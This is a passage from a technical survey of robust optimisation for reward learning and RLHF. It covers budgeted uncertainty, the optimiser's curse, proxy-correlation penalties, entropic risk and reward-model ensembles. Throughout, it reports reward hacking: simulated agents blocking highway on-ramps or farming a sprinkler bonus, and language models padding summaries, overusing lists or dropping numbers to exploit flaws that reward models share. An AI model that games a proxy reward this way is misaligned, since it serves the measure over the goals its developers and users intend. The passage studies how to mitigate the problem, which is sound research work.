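The third test, on the NETLIB problem PILOT4, was less encouraging. PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, and Bertsimas and Sim let its uncertain coefficients vary by 2%. Complete protection worsened the objective by about 7%, and a smaller budget reduced this loss only slightly unless the designer accepted a high chance of breaking a constraint. Bertsimas and Sim suspected this was because the constraints had few uncertain coefficients, which leaves little room for errors to cancel. The 7% loss is consistent with the 1% ceiling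 found across the library by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, whose tests protected against errors a twentieth of the size.

A budget can also help when the data are slightly wrong. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, built portfolios from ten assets using 300 months of returns. They compared a budget set with an ellipsoid, a set based on averages of bad returns, and an exact method that minimised the probability of a loss. On the original data, the budget set often gave more cautious portfolios than the alternatives. They then changed every recorded return at random by up to 5%. The trade-off between return and risk hardly changed for the budget portfolios, but it became much worse for all the others. They ran only one random trial but describe the result as typical.

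### Budgets for reward weights

Suppose a reward function has four weights, each with a nominal value of 1 and a possible error of up to 0.5 in either direction. Policy A collects 12 units of one feature, and policy B collects 2.5 units of each of the four features. An error in the weight on A's feature can reduce A's reward by up to 6, while an error in any one of the four weights can reduce B's reward by up to 1.25.

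| Γ | Worst-case value of A | Worst-case value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 8.75 | B |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | B |
| 3 | 6 | 6.25 | B |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | A |

Mixing the two policies doesn't improve the worst case at any of these budgets. The first unit of budget lowers A's value as far as any budget can, because A depends on a single weight. B loses a little more with each unit, and by the fourth it is below A. The price of robustness is therefore 0 with no protection, 2 with a budget of 1 to 3, and 0 again with complete protection. A larger budget always lowers the value the designer can guarantee, but doesn't always make the policy more diversified.

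The portfolio reverses in the same way. At Γ = 0, the investor puts everything into stock 150, which has the highest average return. At moderate values of Γ, the investor spreads the money over many stocks, and from about 17 to 40, over all of them. Above about 40, the investor puts everything into stock 1. Diversification has no value when every stock can do as badly as possible at once. In that case, the spread portfolio returns only about 1.01, while stock 1 returns 1.127.

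The sensible choice depends on how the errors arise. Suppose each of the four reward weights is independently 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. A is then worth only 6 half the time, while B is worth less than 6 only if all four weights are low, a one in sixteen chance. A designer facing independent errors would have good reason to prefer B, even though complete protection requires choosing A.

Only the lawn's weight is uncertain in the delivery example, so the budget can't take advantage of errors in different weights cancelling out. If r1 is nominal, a budget of Γ allows a lawn weight as low as −Γ, so choosing Γ is just another way of deciding how bad trampling might be. The robot takes the shortcut until Γ reaches 0.83 and the familiar route after that.

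Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, apply the budget to agents that act over many steps. They limit the number of states whose parameters differ from their nominal values, rather than the number of features with the wrong weight. This limit, like the linked sets in the previous section, stops the opponent from choosing the worst reward in every state. They prove that an agent can find the best policy in polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain.

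Bertsimas and Sim justify a small budget by letting every coefficient be somewhat wrong and relying on the errors to cancel. Mannor and colleagues instead assume that the parameters of most states are exactly right and that deviations are rare and independent. If each of 1,000 states has a 1% chance of deviating, then by their formula a budget of 22 states covers the true parameters with 99% confidence. They tested a related version, in which deviations could change from day to day, on a shop that sometimes faced a sudden rush of customers. A budget close to the expected number of rushes did almost as well as knowing how often rushes occurred, and better than either ignoring rushes or preparing for one every day.

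The efficient algorithm may return a policy that chooses some actions at random. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, point out that this is often unacceptable, for example when choosing between medical treatments or driving a car near pedestrians. They prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two time steps and only one reward that can deviate. For this case they give a fast algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of the best possible value. Even the best deterministic policy can have a worst-case value that is smaller than that of the best randomised policy by any factor.

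### Shared errors

A budget well below n is safe only if errors cancel, and errors in a learned reward often have a common cause. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that people tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models pick up this preference. A reward model with this bias overrates long answers about history, cooking and law. Counting these as three independent errors would make the reward look safer than it is.

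Bertsimas and Sim have a version of their model for correlated data. It attributes the errors to K independent sources:

w_j = ŵ_j + Σ_k g_kj η_k

Each η_k is symmetric and lies between −1 and 1, and g_kj is the effect of source k on weight j. Source k can lower a policy's reward by at most |Σ_j g_kj μ_j|. The protection term is now the sum of the Γ largest of these amounts, and the failure bound becomes exp(−Γ²/2K), which no longer depends on the number of weights.

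If five sources cause all the errors in 200 weights, a designer who treats the errors as independent will think a budget of 33.9 out of 200 is enough to keep the chance of failure to 1%, when the correct budget is all 5 of the 5 sources. In the knapsack problem, if each source determined the errors in 40 of the items, the bound would require complete protection, which reduces the optimal value by 5.5% instead of about 1.5%.

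Shared errors can also reverse the choice between A and B. If one source moves all four weights together, B can lose 5 and A can lose 6 once the budget reaches 1. The worst case is then 5 for B and 6 for A, so A is better at every budget, and spreading across features gives no protection. With two sources that each move two weights, B is better at a budget of 1, with a worst case of 7.5 against 6 for A, and A is better at a budget of 2.

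To use this model, a designer must know the sources and how strongly each affects every weight. An engineer may know that two parts came from the same supplier, but a developer who trains a reward model on human comparisons usually has no list of the sources and their effects, and an ensemble trained on the same comparisons doesn't provide one.

### Errors that optimisation selects

The bound also assumes that errors are as likely to help the chosen policy as to hurt it. This is reasonable for a factory, where the amount of steel in a product doesn't depend on whether the plan includes that product. A learned reward is different because optimisation favours whatever the estimate overrates.

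Suppose there are 400 features, each truly worth 1, and training independently estimates each as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The designer knows that no estimate is off by more than 0.5. About half the estimates are 1.5, and the optimiser finds a policy that collects one unit of each of 200 features with that estimate. The policy's nominal value is 300. A budget of 33.9 subtracts about 17, so the designer is 99% confident that the policy is worth at least 283. Its true value is 200. The errors were independent when the estimates were made, but the optimiser chose features with high estimates, so all 200 estimates are too high. Only complete protection, which subtracts 100, gives the correct value.

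Statisticians call this effect the optimiser's curse, or the winner's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on GreaterWrong, quotes an illustration from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are all worth 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

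*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect when a system tests K candidate changes on fresh data and picks the one with the best score:

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With three equally good options, h² is 0 and κ is 0.85, which gives Smith and Winkler's figure. If real differences and errors contribute equally to the variance, h² is ½, and a search over a thousand candidates overstates the winner's value by about 2.3 times the standard deviation of a single error.

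Requiring a change to look beneficial before accepting it can make the bias worse. The same paper considers a single change that causes harm of size e, measured with a normal error whose standard deviation is also e. The measurement is unbiased, but if the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the error averages about 1.53e in the cases where the change is accepted.

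One remedy is to correct the nominal values before setting the budget. The formula implies that a designer should move each estimate towards the average estimate, keeping only the fraction h² of its distance from that average. In the example with 400 features, h² is 0, so every weight moves back to about 1 and the overstatement disappears. But the designer has to know h², the share of the variation between learned rewards that is real, and can't read it directly from comparisons.

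The other remedy is to make the candidate set large enough to contain the true reward with high probability, like the ellipsoid around reward weights learned from comparisons. If the true reward is in the set, every policy is worth at least its worst-case value, however the optimiser found it. The budget and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's smaller ellipsoid give a weaker guarantee, because their bounds apply only to a policy chosen without regard to the errors. The stronger guarantee requires a larger set. In the example with 150 stocks, the ellipsoid needs a θ of about 12.2 to contain every possible combination of returns, whereas Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used 1.5.

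Either remedy can fail if the designer measures the errors in the wrong place. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which past treatments, numbered from 0 to 1, were chosen completely at random. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly and predicts the best outcome at treatment 1, where the real outcome is zero. The average error on past data is tiny because few past treatments were close to 1. A designer who used that average to set the ranges d_j would make them far too narrow for the policy the optimiser chose, and even a budget of n would not cover the loss.

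## Worst cases that reduce to a penalty

The treatment example shows why a margin of error should widen as a policy moves away from the data. For some candidate sets it does so automatically, because a formula gives the lowest value over the whole set. Maximin then becomes

choose the π that maximises (estimated value of π) − (penalty for π)

A designer can train for this objective with ordinary reinforcement learning, without searching for the worst-case reward function. The protection terms for portfolios and reward weights also have this form. In reward learning, the penalty usually measures how far a policy departs from the behaviour the data cover.

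### An ellipsoid of reward weights

As we saw, comparisons can confine the reward weights to an ellipsoid around the estimate ŵ. The matrix V, built from the differences between compared runs, sets its shape. Call its radius c, and let x be a policy's feature totals minus those of the baseline, so that the policy's gain over the baseline is w·x. The opponent picks the error e = w − ŵ that makes e·x as low as possible. Stretching the space by V^½ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius c, where the lowest point lies directly opposite the stretched version of x. The worst-case gain is

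ŵ·x − c √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The square root is a distance from the baseline. By this measure, a step is short if the compared runs often differed in that direction and long if they rarely did.

Suppose people compared 100 pairs of responses that differed by one unit of politeness and four pairs that differed by one unit of technical detail. Both estimated weights are 1, and c is 2. An extra unit of politeness carries a penalty of 2/√100 = 0.2, so its worst-case gain is 0.8. An extra unit of detail carries a penalty of 2/√4 = 1, so its worst-case gain is 0. If no pair differed in humour, V contains only its small constant term in that direction. If that constant is 0.01, an extra unit of humour carries a penalty of 2/√0.01 = 20.

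Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this rule. Their guarantee follows from a short argument. Let π̂ be the policy the rule chooses and π* the best policy under the true weights. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, then

- π̂ is worth at least its worst-case value;
- its worst-case value is at least that of π*, because the rule chose π̂;
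- the worst-case value of π* is at most two penalties below its true value, one because the estimate may be too low and one because the rule subtracts the penalty.

π̂ therefore falls short of π* by at most twice the penalty on π*. This bound does not depend on the penalties on other policies, so the data need to cover only one good policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this single-policy coverage and distinguish it from all-policy coverage. A designer who maximises the estimate without a penalty needs all-policy coverage, because a single overrated policy can mislead the optimiser.

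Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which following the estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. More data can fail to help the estimate if, for example, people compared a poor response only once and it happened to win. The likelihood of that single win rises with the response's reward, so the best-fitting reward is the highest the designer allows. Thousands of comparisons between other responses may do nothing to correct it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for data with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic rule's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

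However, the constants can be large. The radius contains the factor 2 + eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ, where m is the largest reward the designer allows. This factor is about 4 when m is close to 0 and about 150 when m is 5. It grows with m because people almost always choose the better of two responses when the reward gap is large, so their choices reveal little about the gap's exact size.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first weight, because the first feature is the same in both. The first action's penalty grows without limit as the constant in V shrinks if the baseline is zero, but stays small if the baseline is the second action. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

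This formula requires a reward that is linear in known features. When the reward model is entirely a neural network, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model instead. That penalty is normally a KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for each response to the starting model's.

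Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead apply a distance penalty directly. Their reward model compresses each response into a list of numbers, s, and its training discourages s from carrying information that does not help predict people's preferences. The language model then maximises

reward − k √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the starting model's responses, and k sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same shape as the ellipsoid's penalty, although Σ describes what the starting model writes rather than what people compared. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking lay much further from m than normal ones.

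With the same reward model and Llama2-7B as the language model, the distance penalty beat a KL penalty in 57% of comparisons on prompts about helpfulness and lost in 13%. On prompts about harmlessness, it won 30% and lost 24%. GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and flagged the hacking. Hacked responses did not stand out this way in an ordinary reward model, so the method depends on the compression.

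### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Sometimes the designer knows only that a proxy reward usually agrees with the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated highway where an AI system controls a few of the cars. The true goal is a short commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a system trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

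The earlier set of rewards with correlation ρ to a proxy suits this problem, with normal driving as the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* finds the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the reward into a part along the proxy and a part orthogonal to it gives the same answer.

The proxy P and the true reward r are each shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's visits. For each state-action pair, L is the new policy's visit frequency divided by the reference policy's. If avg denotes an average over the reference policy's visits, the new policy's average proxy reward is G = avg(L·P), and its average true reward is avg(L·r).

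1. Split the reward into r = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) N. The opponent chooses N, which has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P.
2. Split the change in visits into L − 1 = G·P + Q. Here Q is the part of the change that the proxy doesn't explain.
3. Multiply the two. The cross terms vanish, which leaves avg(L·r) = ρG + √(1 − ρ²) avg(Q·N).
4. The lowest possible avg(Q·N) is minus the standard deviation of Q, which the opponent reaches by making N proportional to −Q. The variance of Q is χ² − G², where χ² = avg((L − 1)²).

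The worst-case value is therefore

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies, and it is 0 when those frequencies match. The least favourable reward is low wherever the policy goes more often than the proxy score can explain.

Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally among four situations. The proxy gives two of them +1 and the other two −1. Three new policies spend all their time in the two high-scoring situations, so each has a proxy gain of 1:

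| Time in the two high-scoring situations | G | χ² | Worst case at ρ = 0.4 | Worst case at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| About 85% and 15% | 1 | 2 | −0.52 | 0.46 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.28 |

The correlation fixes the average true reward of the two high-scoring situations at ρ, so a policy that splits its time equally between them earns ρ under every candidate. But it doesn't fix the reward of each situation. At ρ = 0.4, one could be worth −0.90 and the other 1.70, and a policy that spent all its time in the first would earn −0.90. The penalty therefore applies to favouring some high-scoring situations over others that the proxy rates equally well, not to moving towards high proxy scores in general.

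The worst-case value is positive exactly when G² is greater than (1 − ρ²)χ². For the policy in the middle row, that requires ρ to be above 0.71. The reference policy always scores 0, so if no policy meets this condition, maximin chooses the reference policy.

### A looser bound with the same purpose

Laidlaw and colleagues had already derived a penalty from the same assumption. They prove that the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least

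(1/ρ) × (G − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²)

Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the part in brackets. For the policy with G = 1 and χ² = 2, the bound is −0.74 at ρ = 0.4 and 0.43 at ρ = 0.9. The exact worst cases are a little higher, at −0.52 and 0.46 respectively.

The bound and the exact worst case are positive for the same policies, so either one identifies the policies that are certain to beat the reference. But the policy with the highest bound may not have the highest worst case. At ρ = 0.9, a policy with G = 1 and χ² = 1 has a worst case of 0.90 and a bound of 0.63, while one with G = 2 and χ² = 10 has a worst case of 0.73 and a bound of 0.69. Maximin therefore selects the first policy and ORPO the second.

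L cannot be calculated directly in a large environment, so both methods estimate it from the output of a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, whereas ORPO's penalty compares how often they visit each state and action. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the reference policy when only actions are compared, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Jiang and Xie explain how small differences in action compound: if a new policy is up to C times as likely as the old one to take each action, a run of H steps can be up to Cᴴ times as likely. With C = 2 and 20 steps,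 that is about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

The two penalties also grow at different rates. If the new policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference policy instead of 10 times, the KL term for that situation doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of L, while the χ² term grows about tenfold.

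Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. Besides the highway and diabetes simulations, there was a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn a bonus by standing at a sprinkler. In the fifth, a language model trained on a small reward model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

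| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

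In every case, training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and training with the χ² penalty did better. However, each result is for the best penalty strength. The experimenters used the true reward to find that strength, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do.

### Testing the exact worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* compares the exact maximin objective with ORPO in the same five environments. The experimenters trained a policy for each ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best worst case, which doesn't require the true reward. Rewards in this table are in standard deviations above the reference policy's average:

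| Environment | Chosen ρ | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Maximin had the better worst case in every environment, as expected of a method that trains for it, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five. Part of maximin's advantage comes from a more thoroughly trained discriminator. When the experimenters trained ORPO's discriminator as thoroughly, ORPO's worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 in the glucose environment and rose to −1.1 in the tomato environment, above maximin's. The worst cases leave out situations that the reference policy never visited, where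 the candidate reward functions can give arbitrarily low reward. In the tomato environment, maximin spent the least time in such situations.

The reference policy scores 0 under every candidate reward function, so an exact solution would never score below 0. All the worst cases in the table are negative, so none of these policies is certain to beat the reference. The training algorithm estimates L and improves the policy in small steps, so it found policies more robust than ORPO's but not the maximin policy.

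The results also depend heavily on ρ. In Traffic, only ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4 produced a policy with a better true reward than the reference policy. In the tomato environment, the unscaled true reward was 8.24 at ρ = 0.4 but 0.16 at ρ = 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. A designer who can obtain the true reward for a sample of situations could estimate ρ from that sample. For example, a correlation of 0.5 in 100 independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer would use 0.34.

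A linear variant of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This rules out many implausible candidates, so the policy can be less cautious. The experimenters trained the linear variant using the proxy's features, then measured its worst case over linear rewards that used the true reward's features instead. In Traffic, where commute time replaced speed, its worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12. In Pandemic, where political cost was added, it fell from 0.65 to −0.17. The general maximin policy's worst case stayed at −0.06 in Traffic and −1.11 in Pandemic, so the linear variant fell below it in Traffic but stayed above it in Pandemic.

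### An opponent who has to pay

The ellipsoid and the correlation set treat every reward inside them as equally available to the opponent. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution p over the reward of a response. The opponent may replace p with any other distribution q, but must pay β times the KL divergence of q from p. The response's effective reward is

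min over q of { average of r under q + β × KL(q, p) }

To find the minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting q* into the definition of KL turns the expression in brackets into

β × KL(q, q*) − β log Z

The first term is never negative, and it is 0 when q = q*. The effective reward is therefore −β log Z, or

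−β log( average of exp(−r/β) under p )

This is the entropic risk measure. When β is very large, the penalty deters the opponent from changing anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, the penalty vanishes, and the formula gives the lowest reward that has nonzero probability under p.

In the delivery example, suppose r1 has probability 0.9. The familiar route is worth 50 under both candidates, so its effective value is always 50. The shortcut is worth 100 under r1 and 40 under r2:

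| β | Effective value of the shortcut | Opponent's probability for r2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 94 | 10% | Shortcut |
| 100 | 92.1 | 17% | Shortcut |
| 20 | 78.6 | 69% | Shortcut |
| 10 | 62.8 | 98% | Shortcut |
| 1 | 42.3 | Almost 100% | Familiar route |

The robot switches to the familiar route when β falls below about 4.3. If r1 had probability 0.999, the robot would switch at about 1.4. Strict maximin would choose the familiar route in both cases, so the entropic rule keeps some of the information about probabilities that strict maximin discards.

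If p is a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the formula simplifies to

m − σ²/(2β)

which is again an estimate minus a penalty. This connects the entropic rule to the ellipsoid. If the reward weights are normally distributed around ŵ with covariance V⁻¹, then σ² is xᵀV⁻¹x, the square of the distance in the ellipsoid's penalty. The entropic penalty is gentler on small departures from the baseline and harsher on large ones.

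Designers often use the variance formula for distributions that are not normal, where it can be too cautious or not cautious enough. The shortcut's value has a variance of 324, so the formula gives 94 − 162/β. At β = 20 that is 85.9, which is less cautious than the exact 78.6. At β = 1 it is −68, although the shortcut is worth at least 40 under both candidates. Hahami and colleagues show the same excessive pessimism at small β for a set of ten reward models in which two disagree with the other eight. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a few models are not enough to estimate the full shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

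Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. This leaves one fewer number to tune, and it makes the model more pessimistic about rewards when it is freer to move away from that point. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal. The pessimism comes from the decision to assume an opponent, and the mathematics doesn't require it. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives β log(average of exp(r/β)), which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At β = 20, this optimistic version gives the shortcut a value of 98.

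The opponent in this formula chooses a separate distribution for each response, so the policy gains nothing by mixing responses with opposite weaknesses. In the lawn-and-windows example, mixing raised the worst case from 40 to 60 because the same reward had to apply to both routes. If the opponent could choose a different reward for each route, the lawn route would be worth 30 and the window route 40, so no mixture could be worth more than 40.

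### What the penalty does to behaviour

A penalty on distance from a reference policy keeps the new policy close to the reference, whether the alternatives are good or bad. Suppose a language model gives an elegant proof in one of every 10,000 attempts at a problem, and a developer wants it to give that proof every time. Then L is 10,000 for the proof, and √χ² is about 100. Even at ρ = 0.9, the change is certain to be an improvement only if the proxy scores the proof about 44 standard deviations above the model's average response. An equally rare but worthless answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy would need the same score, because the correlation assumption provides no way to distinguish the two.

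The ellipsoid's penalty is more permissive because it depends on features rather than on whole responses. A response that no model has written carries little penalty if it combines features in amounts that people have often compared. This allows some useful novelty, but the features must distinguish good responses from bad ones, because responses with the same features get the same estimate and the same penalty.

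Laidlaw and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the restriction limits improvement. In Traffic and Glucose, training with the χ² penalty on visits improved on the reference about 85% as much as training on the true reward did. In Pandemic, it improved only 11% as much. The proxy there left out political cost, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

Better coverage reduces the penalty on good policies. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose both which pairs of responses to show and whom to ask, since an annotator may be reliable about economics but not about music. Their algorithm picks the combinations of pair and annotator that shrink the ellipsoid's volume fastest, then applies the pessimistic rule. They prove that the shortfall from the best policy falls in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic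 factors, where T is the number of answers collected. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, and they warn that the estimate would be biased if those features could not express people's preferences.

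## Worst-case rewards in language-model training

The penalties in the previous section rely on knowledge that a developer may not have, such as which features capture what people want or how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. The developer can use an ensemble of reward models without knowing either, by scoring each response with every model and keeping the lowest score. This applies the worst-case rule to each response separately, so the model that gives the lowest score can change between responses.

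### Ensembles with a simulated judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and used them in place of human raters to choose between pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of these choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the choices, all starting from the same pretrained network and using the same data, but with the data in different orders and different random starting values in the final layer.

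They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which has the same form as the entropic rule for a normal distribution. Suppose one faulty model gives a worthless response a score of 5, while a second response is slightly good:

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
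| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean picks the worthless response, and the other two rules pick the good one.

The first test used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles improved the true reward by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. As n increased, the true reward never began to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall under the mean when some labels were wrong.

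The second test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Optimising the minimum or using the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it and barely reduced the true reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which removed much of the improvement. The variance between the five reward models helps to explain the difference. With some labels wrong, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the language model towards responses on which the reward models disagreed.

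Taking the minimum did not reduce ordinary quality in these tests. With PPO, it matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty. But the network that judged the results had also supplied the training labels through its choices. Coste and colleagues recommended repeating the experiments on other data and with larger models.

### Errors that the models share

Taking the minimum score across several reward models protects against a bad response only if at least one model doesn't overrate it. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of overrating a bad response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it 0.24% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all five overrate it 30% of the time, and the ensemble is no safer than one model.

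Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used data from human raters to measure how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times to produce five reward models. This let them compare pretrain ensembles, which combine five reward models built on different pretrained models, with fine-tune ensembles, which combine five built on the same one.

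They added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, so that the models have a common zero for each prompt.

All the reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

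For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the largest single reward models beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. Using the mean of a fine-tune ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and using the mean of a pretrain ensemble raised it to 90%. Whether the ensemble used the mean, median or minimum made little difference. The minimum slightly outperformed the mean for summaries when the reward models were small, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall.

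The judge in that comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it could have the same faults. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare responses. This second comparison also showed that ensembles helped, but it showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first.

The language models exploited several errors that every member of the ensemble shared:

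- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the training data had that format.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

If an error raises the scores of every network in an ensemble, no way of combining those scores can correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but not for responses far from the training data, where all the networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

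Later evidence fits this explanation. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much they disagreed on different kinds of text. The disagreement was about the same for ordinary chat as for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, which differed from the training data. A worst-case rule based on that disagreement would be no more cautious about the unfamiliar text.

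The same study shows what the minimum can cost. RewardBench is a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9% |
| Five models, minimum | 82.4% |
| Five models, mean minus half the variance | 84.0% |
| Five models, mean | 84.8% |

Taking the minimum cancelled the benefit of having five models. This can happen when no model is systematically wrong, because the minimum then ranks responses less accurately than the mean. For example, if the five models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45, while the error of their minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67. The minimum also lowers every score by about 1.16 on average, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

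Ensembles also take more memory and computing time, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Sun and colleagues use a single network that outputs an average reward and a standard deviation for each response. They subtract a penalty based on how much the response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. The network scored 84.2% on RewardBench, and the language model kept improving for longer in reinforcement learning than it did with an ordinary reward model, where results peaked at around step 600. The penalty doesn't give a lower bound on the reward, though. If two responses have the same standard deviation, the one whose average is far above the rest gets a smaller penalty because it overlaps less, even if that high average is a mistake.

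### A pessimistic reward model

A developer can also build the caution into a single reward model before training the language model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET. It starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to

minimise V(π_r, r) − V(π_ref, r) + β × (error of r in predicting people's choices)

Here π_r is best-of-n selection using the reward r, and π_ref is a reference model that imitates the responses in the data. Each round of training has three steps:

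1. A language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. The reference model writes a response to the same prompt.
3. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the first response's score relative to the second's, while still predicting people's choices.

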